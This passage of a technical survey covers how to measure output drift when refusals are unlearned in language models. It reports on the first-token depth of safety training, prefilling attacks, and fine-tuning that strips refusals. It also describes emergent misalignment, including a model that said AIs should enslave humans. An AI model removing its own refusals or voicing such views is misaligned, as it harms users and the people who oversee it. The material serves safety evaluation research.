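They then examined how safety training affects token probabilities. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo to write a harmful answer to each instruction, and computed the KL divergence between the chat model and its base model at every token position in these answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Their explanation is that training examples almost never show a refusal that begins after a harmful opening, and a model that always starts by refusing is rarely penalized for later tokens.

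This pattern makes the first token a good place to look for damage. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps, and the output distributions changed most at the earliest positions. Averaging over a whole reply would have diluted such a change. If unlearning shifted the distributions at the first five positions of a 325-token refusal, the length of one they quote, by a total of 2 nats and no others, the average would be 0.4 nats over those five positions and 0.006 over all 325.

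Newer safety training can act much further into the reply. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, worked with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Their reinforcement learning rewards a model for checking during its reasoning whether the user has a malicious purpose, and for giving a final answer that agrees with the check. To see how deep the training had reached, they computed the mean divergence at each position $k$:

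$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(k)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

where $D_k$ contains only the responses with at least $k$ tokens. On safety prompts the divergence stayed high along the response, and on general prompts it stayed very low.

Their curve is harder to interpret at large $k$ because the set $D_k$ shrinks as $k$ grows. Suppose half the responses are short, with a divergence of 0.1 nats at every position, and half are long, with a divergence of 1.0 nats. The mean is 0.55 nats until the short responses end, then jumps to 1.0, although the divergence within each response never changes. A flat or rising curve can therefore result partly from changes in which responses are being averaged. An evaluator can check for this by plotting only the long responses.

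*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a second exception to the early-token pattern, a model that assesses the user's intent before committing to a decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded. Both versions differed sharply from the base model at the first token because the base model starts answering immediately, so a first-token comparison with the base model would mostly have measured the new response format.

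Methods that do not change the weights can also act on the whole response. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes one that starts from an initial response and optimises it over several rounds. In the last round, the divergence from the initial response was close to 8 at some later positions and around 5 at the others.

These studies measured safety training, not unlearning, but they show where to look for changes in the output distribution when unlearning removes a refusal. In an older chat model, most of the change is probably in the first token. A reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens of deliberation before it decides whether to refuse, so unlearning could reverse the decision without changing how the deliberation begins.

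### Adding up a whole reply

Over complete replies, the divergence between two models obeys a chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t\ge 1}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions over complete replies to the prompt $x$. The expectation is over partial replies sampled from the reference model, and any terms after a reply ends are zero. Every term is nonnegative, so the first-token divergence is a lower bound on the total.

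To extend the three-token example by one position, suppose that after "I" the reference continues with "can't" 95% of the time and "can" 5% of the time, while the unlearned model is equally likely to use either. The divergence at that position is 0.49 nats, and the reference starts with "I" in 90% of replies, so the second position adds 0.45 nats. If the models agree after every other opening, the total over two tokens is 0.92 nats, nearly twice the first-token figure. The first-token divergence could even be zero, with both models starting with "I" equally often, while one went on to refuse and the other to help.

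Whether a reply counts as a refusal depends on the whole reply. Pinsker's inequality limits how far a refusal rate can move when the KL divergence is small, so it needs the total divergence over the reply, not just the first term.

The rule does not hold for Jensen-Shannon divergence. JensUn's loss adds up the divergence at each token, and this sum can grow with the length of the reply, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence between distributions over whole replies never exceeds 0.693 nats.

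### Whose text the models read

Beyond the first token, both models need some text to continue. Only if the reference model wrote that text does the chain rule hold, so that the divergences at each token add up to the divergence between the two models' replies. Many evaluations instead use fixed responses, which lack this property but take little compute and let an evaluator compare dozens of checkpoints on the same words. The harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used are an extreme case, because the chat models would almost never have written them. They show how a model behaves once someone has forced it past its refusal, which is useful for judging prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the reply. When the reply began with enough harmful words, the chat models continued harmfully more than half the time.

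When the prompts are harmful, sampling from the reference gives mostly refusals. In the worked example, only one sampled reply in twenty opens with "Sure", so the evaluator learns little about what the unlearned model does after that opening. When the replies are sampled from the unlearned model instead, nine in twenty open that way. Qi and colleagues took the same approach in their fine-tuning study. They scored the fine-tuned model's own replies and used its probabilities as the weights, which amounts to reverse KL.

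The model that writes the text can determine the result. *SafeSteer* (2026) compares log-probabilities along sampled responses to find the tokens that matter for safety. When the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses, the method selected mostly line breaks and other formatting, and training on those tokens badly damaged the model's safety. *SafeSteer* attributes this to the model's inability to keep up a refusal beyond the first few tokens, which left few later positions where safety was at stake. The method picked out the right tokens only when the responses came from a model steered to keep refusing.

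Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, avoid choosing a side. Their metric, FADE, samples replies from both models and scores every reply under both:

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the sum of forward KL and reverse KL over whole replies. For the first token of the worked example, the sum would be 1.23 nats. Cho and colleagues use a retrained model as $P$ and draw 100 answers to each question from each model. They sample from the full distribution because dropping improbable tokens would bias the estimate.

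Cho and colleagues built FADE after finding that TOFU's own test depends heavily on which answers it scores. Its result, forget quality, is the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, so zero is ideal and large negative numbers are bad. Gradient ascent on 1% of the authors improved forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, but the unlearned model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word. TOFU scores a paraphrase of each correct answer, and gradient ascent had mainly changed the probabilities the model gave to the paraphrases. Scoring the original wording instead lowered forget quality to −31.05.

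In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on TOFU's fictional authors, and 1%, 5% or 10% of them were then removed with one of five methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO) or an inverted hinge loss (IHL). The baseline was FADE between retrained models that differed only in their random seeds, and no method came near it. DPO and NPO often levelled off far above the baseline, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from the retrained model as training went on. IHL looked almost perfect by forget quality when 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, but FADE still showed a large gap.

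The answers to one question, about the profession of an invented author's father, show why. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of two wrong but plausible answers, so a lower number means a more probable answer.

| Model | "a professional videographer" | "a dermatologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, seed A | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Retrained, seed B | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrained, seed C | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 18.0 |
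| NPO | 25.1 | 24.0 |
| IHL | 181.6 | 162.1 |
| Gradient difference | 1520 | 1408 |
| Gradient ascent | 1856 | 1728 |

The retrained models guess, and their guesses tend to be similar. By contrast, the IHL model repeated the word "the", the gradient-ascent model repeated "narratives", and one of the DPO model's most likely replies was that its understanding did not cover the subject. A developer might well prefer the DPO model's reply to an invented profession. Under FADE, this reply counts as a failure, which is correct if the aim is to match retraining, but the score does not distinguish a polite refusal from gibberish.

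The calculation works equally well with an aligned reference model as $P$. On non-target prompts, it would then measure drift over whole replies and account for both lost and newly gained behaviour, without retraining.

### Estimating KL from samples

For a single prompt, the first-token divergence has no sampling error, because the evaluator has every token's probability under both models. When it is averaged over prompts, its only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. The divergence over whole replies is a sum over every possible text, so in practice evaluators have to estimate it.

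The usual Monte Carlo method samples replies from the reference and averages $\ln(P/Q)$ over them. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this estimate is right on average but noisy. It can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the three-token example, one draw in ten gives a negative value.

One popular remedy, which Schulman proposed in 2020, adds $Q/P-1$ to each term. This addition averages zero, so the estimate stays unbiased, and it makes every term non-negative. However, it is not guaranteed to reduce the noise. The third option in the table, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator that Amini and colleagues recommend, replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position.

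| Estimator | Drawn "I" | Drawn "Sure" | Drawn other | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.693 | −2.197 | −0.693 | 0.479 | 0.68 |
| Schulman's | 0.193 | 5.803 | 0.307 | 0.479 | 1.22 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0 |

Schulman's estimator does worst here because "Sure" became nine times as likely. The reference rarely produces that token, but when it does, the added term is 8. A model that has begun to comply with requests it used to refuse will produce ratios like this, so the estimator is a poor choice for measuring lost refusals.

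The Rao-Blackwellised estimator has no noise at the first token, where it is the exact calculation. Over a longer reply, it uses the chain rule to add up the exact divergences at each token along text sampled from the reference, so only the choice of text is random. In the two-token extension above, its standard deviation per reply is 0.15 nats, compared with 1.03 for plain Monte Carlo, so it needs about a fiftieth as many replies for the same precision. It takes no extra computation, since the models produce the full distributions anyway. Amini and colleagues proved that its variance never exceeds that of plain Monte Carlo. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, the estimator gave the most stable estimates of all the methods they tried.

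FADE uses plain Monte Carlo and takes the absolute value of each of its two terms, so that a negative error in one cannot cancel the other. This raises the estimate when the true divergence is close to zero, because errors in either direction count as distance. The effect is negligible for a model that repeats "narratives", but it could matter to a developer trying to show that a non-target concept has drifted very little.

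Unlearning results also vary from run to run, and sampling more replies from one model does not remove that variation. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) repeated training and unlearning of face-recognition models with ten seeds and compared each result with a retrained model. For a method that retrains on random labels, the gap in accuracy on the forget set averaged −48.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 34.0. The forget set held fewer than 20 images and changed with the seed, so part of that spread reflects the difficulty of particular images. Even so, a claim about an unlearning method requires several runs, because the divergence from a single run describes only that run.

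### Testing whether a difference is real

Two-sample tests address the narrower question of whether two sets of samples differ by more than chance would produce. The tester computes a distance between the sets, then repeatedly shuffles the samples between them and recomputes the distance. If the original distance exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the hypothesis that both sets came from the same distribution.

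Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, built such tests for a broad family of divergences that includes KL. Their method does not need the models' probabilities. It estimates the ratio of the two distributions from samples alone, using a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two samples are. Of particular interest for unlearning is the hockey-stick divergence:

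$$\mathrm{HS}_\gamma(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v \max\big(P(v)-\gamma\,Q(v),\,0\big)$$

The hockey-stick divergence counts only the probability that $P$ assigns in excess of $\gamma$ times what $Q$ assigns. With $\gamma=e^{\varepsilon}$, it measures how far two models violate the $\varepsilon$ limit in the formal definition of unlearning. When $\varepsilon=0$, any difference between the two distributions counts.

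Ribero and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and used four approximate methods to make it forget ten random images. They compared the results with a retrained model. They also tested two other models retrained from scratch without the ten images, one with a different batch size and one with half as many training steps. The samples vary because of random choices in training, such as the order of the data. The table shows how often each test rejected. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is a standard kernel distance.

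| Procedure | MMD, $\varepsilon=0$ | Regularised KL, $\varepsilon=0$ | Hockey-stick, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Three-sample MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining, half the steps | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining, other batch size | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

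At $\varepsilon=0$, the MMD test, a variant of it, and the hockey-stick test all found that every approximate method differed from retraining, but they also rejected both of the retrained models, which had never seen the forgotten images. Raising the tolerance to $\varepsilon=0.1$ did not fix this, since the hockey-stick test rejected a properly retrained model more often than it rejected pruning. The KL-based test mostly missed the differences, and Ribero and colleagues suggest that the estimate may fail in ten dimensions or when the log-ratio is poorly behaved. This problem arises when KL is estimated from samples alone, so it does not affect an evaluator who can read a language model's probabilities directly.

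The last column comes from a three-sample test, which adds the original model to the comparison. It rejects a method when the unlearned model is significantly closer to the original than to the retrained one. Both retrained models passed, and random labels was the only approximate method that did. The implementations were deliberately simple, so the results are not a ranking of the methods. A method can also pass when its model is far from both the original and the retrained model, because the test only compares the two distances.

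Significance tests are of limited use for measuring drift in a language model. An unlearned model and its aligned reference have different weights, so their output distributions almost certainly differ somewhere, and a sensitive test will detect that difference given enough samples. Rejecting the null hypothesis may therefore show only that the sample was large, so the size of the divergence, with an error range, is more informative. The three-sample test is even harder to apply to refusals, because retraining gives no suitable reference for them.

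## What unlearning one kind of refusal did to the others

A developer who unlearns refusals on one subject needs to know whether the model still refuses on others. Mushtaq and colleagues tested this on two safety-trained chat models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. They released a preprint in November 2025 and published the final version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. In separate runs, they used NPO to make each model's own refusals less probable on cybersecurity or on physical safety, which they call "safety". They then compared the unlearned models with the aligned reference models on seven concepts.

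### What counts as a refusal

For five of the concepts, another language model read each prompt and reply and judged whether the reply was a refusal. The five concepts were cybersecurity, physical safety, privacy, medical and legal matters, and sensitive content, which covers nudity, violence and gore. The judge counted explicit refusals, changes of subject and harmless answers to harmful requests as refusals. Advising against a dangerous stunt when asked about it still counts as refusing, so rewording refusals in this way would not lower a model's score.

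Bias and toxicity needed a different rule for counting refusals. A typical bias prompt describes two people of different religions who fled the scene of a bombing and asks which one planted the bomb. A good answer is that the story doesn't say. The judge often didn't recognise such answers as refusals, so Mushtaq and colleagues asked it instead whether the reply was biased or toxic, and counted every other reply as a refusal. A score of 100 on bias therefore means no reply was biased, even if the model never declined to answer.

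Alongside MMLU accuracy, they report how often the models refused harmless prompts in a test called XSTest.

### Refusals after each intervention

The table gives refusal scores in percent, except in the last row. "Cyber" and "physical" mark the concept whose refusals Mushtaq and colleagues unlearned.

| Test | Mistral, aligned | Mistral, cyber | Mistral, physical | Qwen, aligned | Qwen, cyber | Qwen, physical |
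|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
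| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 10.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.5 |

Unlearning either kind of refusal removed most refusals of that kind, but the effects on the other kind were very uneven. Unlearning physical-safety refusals lowered Qwen's refusal rate on cybersecurity prompts from 93% to 13%, almost as far as unlearning cybersecurity refusals directly, which lowered it to 10%. Mistral showed the same pattern, with its cybersecurity refusal rate falling to 10% after physical-safety unlearning and 6% after cybersecurity unlearning. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a much weaker effect on physical-safety refusals, lowering Qwen's rate from 98% to 91%, although Mistral's fell from 94% to 64%.

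The Qwen physical-safety run changed more of the model than the other runs, so some of its wider damage may come from the stronger intervention. In Mistral, however, the two runs did not differ in this way, and the physical-safety run still did far more damage to other concepts.

Counting percentage points understates the damage on concepts where the aligned model already answered most prompts. As a share of the original refusals, the losses on some other concepts were about as large as those on the target, or larger. Mistral's privacy score fell by 18.5 points, but this was two thirds of the refusals it started with. The same intervention removed 64% of its refusals on medical and legal matters and 85% on cybersecurity, compared with 61% on the target. In Qwen, physical-safety unlearning removed 80% of refusals on sensitive content and 81% on the target.

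Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 51.5% to 10.5%. A developer might welcome this drop on its own, but alongside the other losses it suggests that the model had become less likely to refuse prompts of any kind. Mistral's results fit this explanation less well. After physical-safety unlearning, it still refused 34.5% of harmless prompts, down from 42%, but only 10% of cybersecurity prompts. A uniform loss of refusals would have lowered both rates by a similar proportion.

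MMLU accuracy barely reflected these changes in refusals. Qwen scored 71.5% after either intervention, although one version had lost most of its cybersecurity refusals as a side effect and the other had kept most of its refusals outside the target. Accuracy was stable partly because Mushtaq and colleagues used a sample of MMLU subjects to choose which checkpoint to keep.

Fine-tuning copies of both models on compliant answers about the target concept also reduced refusals on other concepts. When the target was physical safety, Qwen's bias score dropped to 34.5 after fine-tuning, compared with 62 after unlearning, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 65.5%. Unlearning preserved more refusals than fine-tuning on five of the six non-target concepts for Qwen, but fewer on four of the six for Mistral. Unlearning doesn't require collecting harmful answers, but these results don't show that it is consistently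 more precise than fine-tuning.

The scores have no error ranges, so small differences call for caution. The bias test has 200 prompts, so Qwen's fall from 100 to 94.5 after cybersecurity unlearning is a difference of 11 prompts. The cybersecurity test has only 100 prompts, but the fall from 93 to 13 is far too large to be explained by which prompts were chosen. The size of that fall could still vary between training runs.

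### The divergence curve

Mushtaq and colleagues plotted Qwen's first-token divergence for each concept during the physical-safety intervention. Divergence on the non-target concepts rose as training proceeded, which they interpret as growing interference between concepts.

The model that moved away from its reference also refused less often on every non-target concept, so the divergence and refusal results agree in direction. But Mushtaq and colleagues do not report a correlation between the two. They give refusal scores only for the checkpoint they selected, so readers cannot tell whether a concept's refusals began to fall when its divergence began to rise or later.

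There is also only one set of curves. The Qwen cybersecurity run would have been a useful comparison because the model kept most of its non-target refusals. If first-token divergence tracks lost refusals, the non-target curves in that run should have stayed low. If they rose just as much, the divergence would mainly reflect changes in wording. With two models and two interventions, Mushtaq and colleagues had 24 pairs of non-target divergence and refusal loss, and plotting them would have been a simple first test of whether one predicts the other.

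Their refusal scores do put a lower limit on how far the models must have moved. Sorting replies into refusals and everything else can never raise the divergence, just as combining tokens cannot. If the scores reflect replies sampled at random from each model, then Qwen's drop from 93 to 13 on cybersecurity implies an average forward divergence over whole replies of at least

$$0.93\ln\frac{0.93}{0.13}+0.07\ln\frac{0.07}{0.87}\approx 1.65\text{ nats}$$

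The same calculation gives at least 1.57 nats for physical safety, the target, and at least 0.48 for bias. Comparing these lower bounds with the first-token values at the selected checkpoint could show how much of the change comes later in the reply. For instance, if the first-token value for cybersecurity were 0.5 nats, more than two thirds of the divergence would have to come after the first token.

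The first token is also less informative for bias, because good answers lack the stock opening of an ordinary refusal. A good answer might begin "The story doesn't say", and a biased one might also begin with "The" before naming somebody, so the two would differ only in later tokens.

An unsuccessful run on Qwen showed the opposite problem. Before unlearning, the model answered a question about walking off the side of an apartment block by warning against it in plain prose. Afterwards, it wrote a short Python function that returned "False". Mushtaq and colleagues saw similar changes on other prompts, while the overall refusal rate stayed high. A switch from prose to code should cause a large first-token divergence, even though the model still gives the safe answer.

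The rule for choosing a checkpoint had a similar gap because it required only that accuracy on a few MMLU subjects had barely fallen, which protects general knowledge but not refusals. Under this rule, Mushtaq and colleagues selected a checkpoint at which Qwen had gone from refusing to complying on four fifths of its cybersecurity prompts. A developer could add a limit on non-target refusal loss, measured on prompts kept apart from the final test. A limit on non-target divergence would take less compute to check at every step, but it only helps if divergence predicts refusal loss, and these experiments don't establish whether it does.

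### Partial repair with retain examples

Next, Mushtaq and colleagues tried to preserve the other refusals. They repeated the physical-safety intervention with an ordinary training loss on a retain set, which contained refusals on the other concepts. The set also included some harmless requests with normal answers, to stop the model from learning to refuse everything. They tried several mixtures and reported the best results.

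| Test | Mistral, aligned | Mistral, no retain set | Mistral, retain set | Qwen, aligned | Qwen, no retain set | Qwen, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
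| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 |

With the retain set, Qwen's cybersecurity score was 55, up from 13 without it and about halfway back to the aligned model's 93. Its bias score was 70, which recovered only a fifth of the loss, and its privacy score did not improve. Mistral recovered all its cybersecurity refusals but less than a third of what it had lost on bias. The retain set had little effect on the unlearning target, physical safety, where Qwen refused slightly fewer prompts than before and Mistral slightly more.

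Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that retain examples can "largely, if not always fully" restore alignment on the affected concepts. That is fair for cybersecurity on Mistral, but "largely" overstates the recovery on Qwen, where half or more of the lost alignment was still missing on several concepts.

Some refusal scores rose above those of the aligned model. With the retain set, Mistral refused a third of the prompts on sensitive content, up from 22.8% originally. The effect was stronger when Mushtaq and colleagues added retain examples to fine-tuning instead of unlearning, which raised Mistral's cybersecurity score from its original 67 to 99. These increases are still a side effect if the aim is to leave other concepts alone. A developer who checks only for lost refusals would miss them, but measuring divergence from the aligned reference model should detect them.

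The repair also depends on knowing which concepts need protection. The retain set contained refusals from the concepts that Mushtaq and colleagues later tested. Refusals for a concept left out of the set might decline as they did in the original runs. Testing the repaired model on such a concept would show whether the protection spreads as readily as the damage does. Mushtaq and colleagues advise testing a broad range of safety concepts whenever someone unlearns refusals, even for a narrow use.

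### Whether this is emergent misalignment

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread of lost refusals emergent misalignment, though the term originally described something different. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) accept the label in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, which lists the study among those that extend the phenomenon to new kinds of training.

Betley and colleagues introduced the term "emergent misalignment" in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, a co-author of the work, describes how the model then answered questions unrelated to code. Asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs, it sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans. It also gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for Nazis, but it still refused most harmful requests. Evans contrasts this model with a jailbroken one, which had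 been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests and showed almost no misalignment on the same neutral questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. They defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The model scored 7% on their misalignment measure because it failed in a few narrow areas, such as its replies to vulnerable users, but it was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning it on incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as a safety-trained model fine-tuned on the same advice.

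A model can therefore be misaligned in this sense and keep most of its refusals, or lack refusals without being broadly misaligned. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, the researcher yongzx makes the same distinction by comparing the test prompts. In jailbreaking studies, researchers ask for something harmful and check whether the model complies. In studies of emergent misalignment, they mostly ask innocent questions and check whether the model says something harmful anyway, and they also look for deception and power-seeking. By this standard, the well-known loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data is not emergent misalignment, even though it is an unexpected side effect of narrow training.

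Lost refusals and emergent misalignment may be related. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports an attempt to reproduce the insecure-code model. The reproduced model's answers seemed more like those of a model that had lost its inhibitions than those of a malicious assistant. For instance, it spoke as a believer when asked about God, and GPT-4o judged its answers far more likely to be human-written than the original model's. If emergent misalignment is a loss of inhibition, lost refusals could be a milder form of it.

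In a reply, the original team pointed out a weakness in this argument. All their fine-tuned models became less coherent, including one trained on secure code, which did not become misaligned. The useful comparison for the insecure-code model would therefore be the secure-code model, not the original model. The post concedes that its hypothesis doesn't neatly fit the secure-code model or the models that became misaligned after training on number sequences.

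*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes a narrower use of the word "emergent". A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may give such advice when asked about money, or bring it up when asked what it wishes for. Neither would count as emergent. The word would apply only if the model became more inclined to act as a generally misaligned character, for example by expressing hostility to humans across many subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues' models changed outside the target subject, but their tests don't show that the models became more inclined to act as such a character.

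The bias scores come closest to the original meaning. The prompts are loaded but don't ask for help with anything dangerous, so a model that names a suspect based on religion has introduced the harm itself. Qwen gave biased answers to 38% of these prompts after physical-safety unlearning and to none before. But it may have become more likely to guess when asked a direct question without becoming malicious.

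"Interference" or "refusal loss" describes the results more accurately. To justify the stronger term, Mushtaq and colleagues would have to ask the unlearned models Betley and colleagues' neutral questions. The name also matters when choosing a remedy. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a developer who used them to restore lost refusals might weaken refusals further.

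### Whether similar concepts suffer more

If a developer could predict which refusals an intervention would damage, they could put examples of them in the retain set beforehand. Mushtaq and colleagues looked for such a warning in the aligned model's activations. For each concept they took 200 prompts and recorded the activation vector $h_i$ at the last token of each, in the fifth layer. They chose this layer because earlier work suggested that models begin to compute whether to refuse in the early to middle layers. They subtracted the mean vector $\bar h$ and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the remaining vectors varied most. This direction, $c$, is the concept vector. Its similarity to an activation $h'$ from another concept is

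$$\cos(c,h')=\frac{c\cdot h'}{\|c\|\,\|h'\|}$$

which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was more similar to physical-safety prompts than to the others, while the physical-safety vector overlapped with every other concept. Refusals followed roughly the same pattern: unlearning cybersecurity refusals mostly weakened refusals on physical safety, and unlearning physical-safety refusals weakened them in almost every area. Mushtaq and colleagues call this correlation notable but give no coefficient.

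The match is suggestive, but it is based on only two interventions in one model at one layer. It also doesn't explain some of the differences between concepts. Physical-safety unlearning lowered Mistral's bias score by 57 points but its toxicity score by only 3.5, although the physical-safety vector overlapped with both. Qwen's results fit the pattern even less well. Cybersecurity unlearning lowered Qwen's physical-safety score by 7 points and its sensitive-content score by 10, so physical safety was not the concept it affected most.

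The way the vector is built is another reason for doubt. Suppose that every cybersecurity prompt produces a value of 5 in one activation, while a second activation varies between −1 and 1. If the mean comes from the same prompts, subtracting it removes the constant 5, so the concept vector points along the second activation and omits the feature that all the prompts share. Principal component analysis also leaves the sign of the direction arbitrary, so a similarity of 0.3 could equally come out as −0.3. Mushtaq and colleagues themselves call the approach simplistic and suggest that methods that learn a model's internal features could give a clearer picture.

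Li and colleagues tested a related idea on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt as one minus the cosine similarity of their activations. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how harmful each reply was. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07, so most of the relationship came from the fine-tuning.

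Those figures somewhat overstate how easy the prediction is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported results from the best layer for each combination, though many other layers gave similar results. Distance did not predict the effect of rewording a prompt. Across paraphrases of the same questions, the correlations were −0.23, −0.03 and 0.07 in three models.

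The form of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment rates fell by 52.5% on average. Two concepts might therefore seem far apart in a model's activations because people phrase requests about them differently, even if the model's refusals of those requests are closely connected.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also supports the general idea. Activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards, and fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in similar directions. But these experiments, like Li and colleagues', taught models harmful behaviour by example rather than unlearning refusals. The same method would suit refusals well. An evaluator could measure how far each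 non-target prompt is from the prompts used for unlearning, then check whether the model stopped refusing it, which would give hundreds of comparisons from a single intervention.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in models that generate images, where unlearning usually means the model can no longer draw a chosen character, object or style. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to name concepts close to the erased one and rank them by relevance. They generated 30 images of each neighbouring concept before and after unlearning. They measured the damage with kernel inception distance, an image counterpart of drift that compares two sets of images using the features an image-recognition network extracts from them.

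Yeats and colleagues erased "Formula 1 car" from Stable Diffusion and measured the effect on similar concepts, including IndyCars and Le Mans prototypes. Concepts that a language model ranked closer to the target tended to change more, whichever unlearning method and language model the researchers used. Rankings from more capable language models matched the damage better. In a separate test, erasing Mickey Mouse affected images of Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh more than those of less similar characters. They also cite earlier work by Bui and colleagues, who found more damage near the target among everyday object categories.

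Each of these rank correlations covers only ten concepts, so it must reach about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. All ten concepts were chosen for being close to the target, so the tests provide little evidence about distant concepts. Yeats and colleagues therefore write cautiously that similar concepts are "potentially damaged more".

Similarity probably predicts the side effects of unlearning better for images than for refusals. An IndyCar and a Formula 1 car share visible parts, so a model that can no longer draw one will also be worse at drawing the other. Requests for malware and questions about dangerous stunts have little content in common, but a model may refuse both through the same internal mechanism. Earlier work that Mushtaq and colleagues cite found that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusals across many subjects. Weakening that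 direction could reduce refusals on subjects that a person or a language model would judge unrelated.

A shared direction cannot be the whole explanation either, because Qwen lost nearly all its cybersecurity refusals but kept most of the others. A symmetric measure of similarity between subjects also cannot fully explain the results, because unlearning physical-safety refusals removed most cybersecurity refusals in both models, while unlearning cybersecurity refusals had much less effect on physical-safety refusals. Until a method can predict that asymmetry, developers have to test each intervention on every subject where refusals matter.

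## How drift grows over training steps and repeated requests

Mushtaq and colleagues found that divergence rose as unlearning went on. A developer needs to know how fast it rises to decide when to stop. A short calculation gives the rate for the first few updates. It also explains how removing one concept damages another, and why drift can stay tiny for a while before it grows quickly.

### The effect of one update

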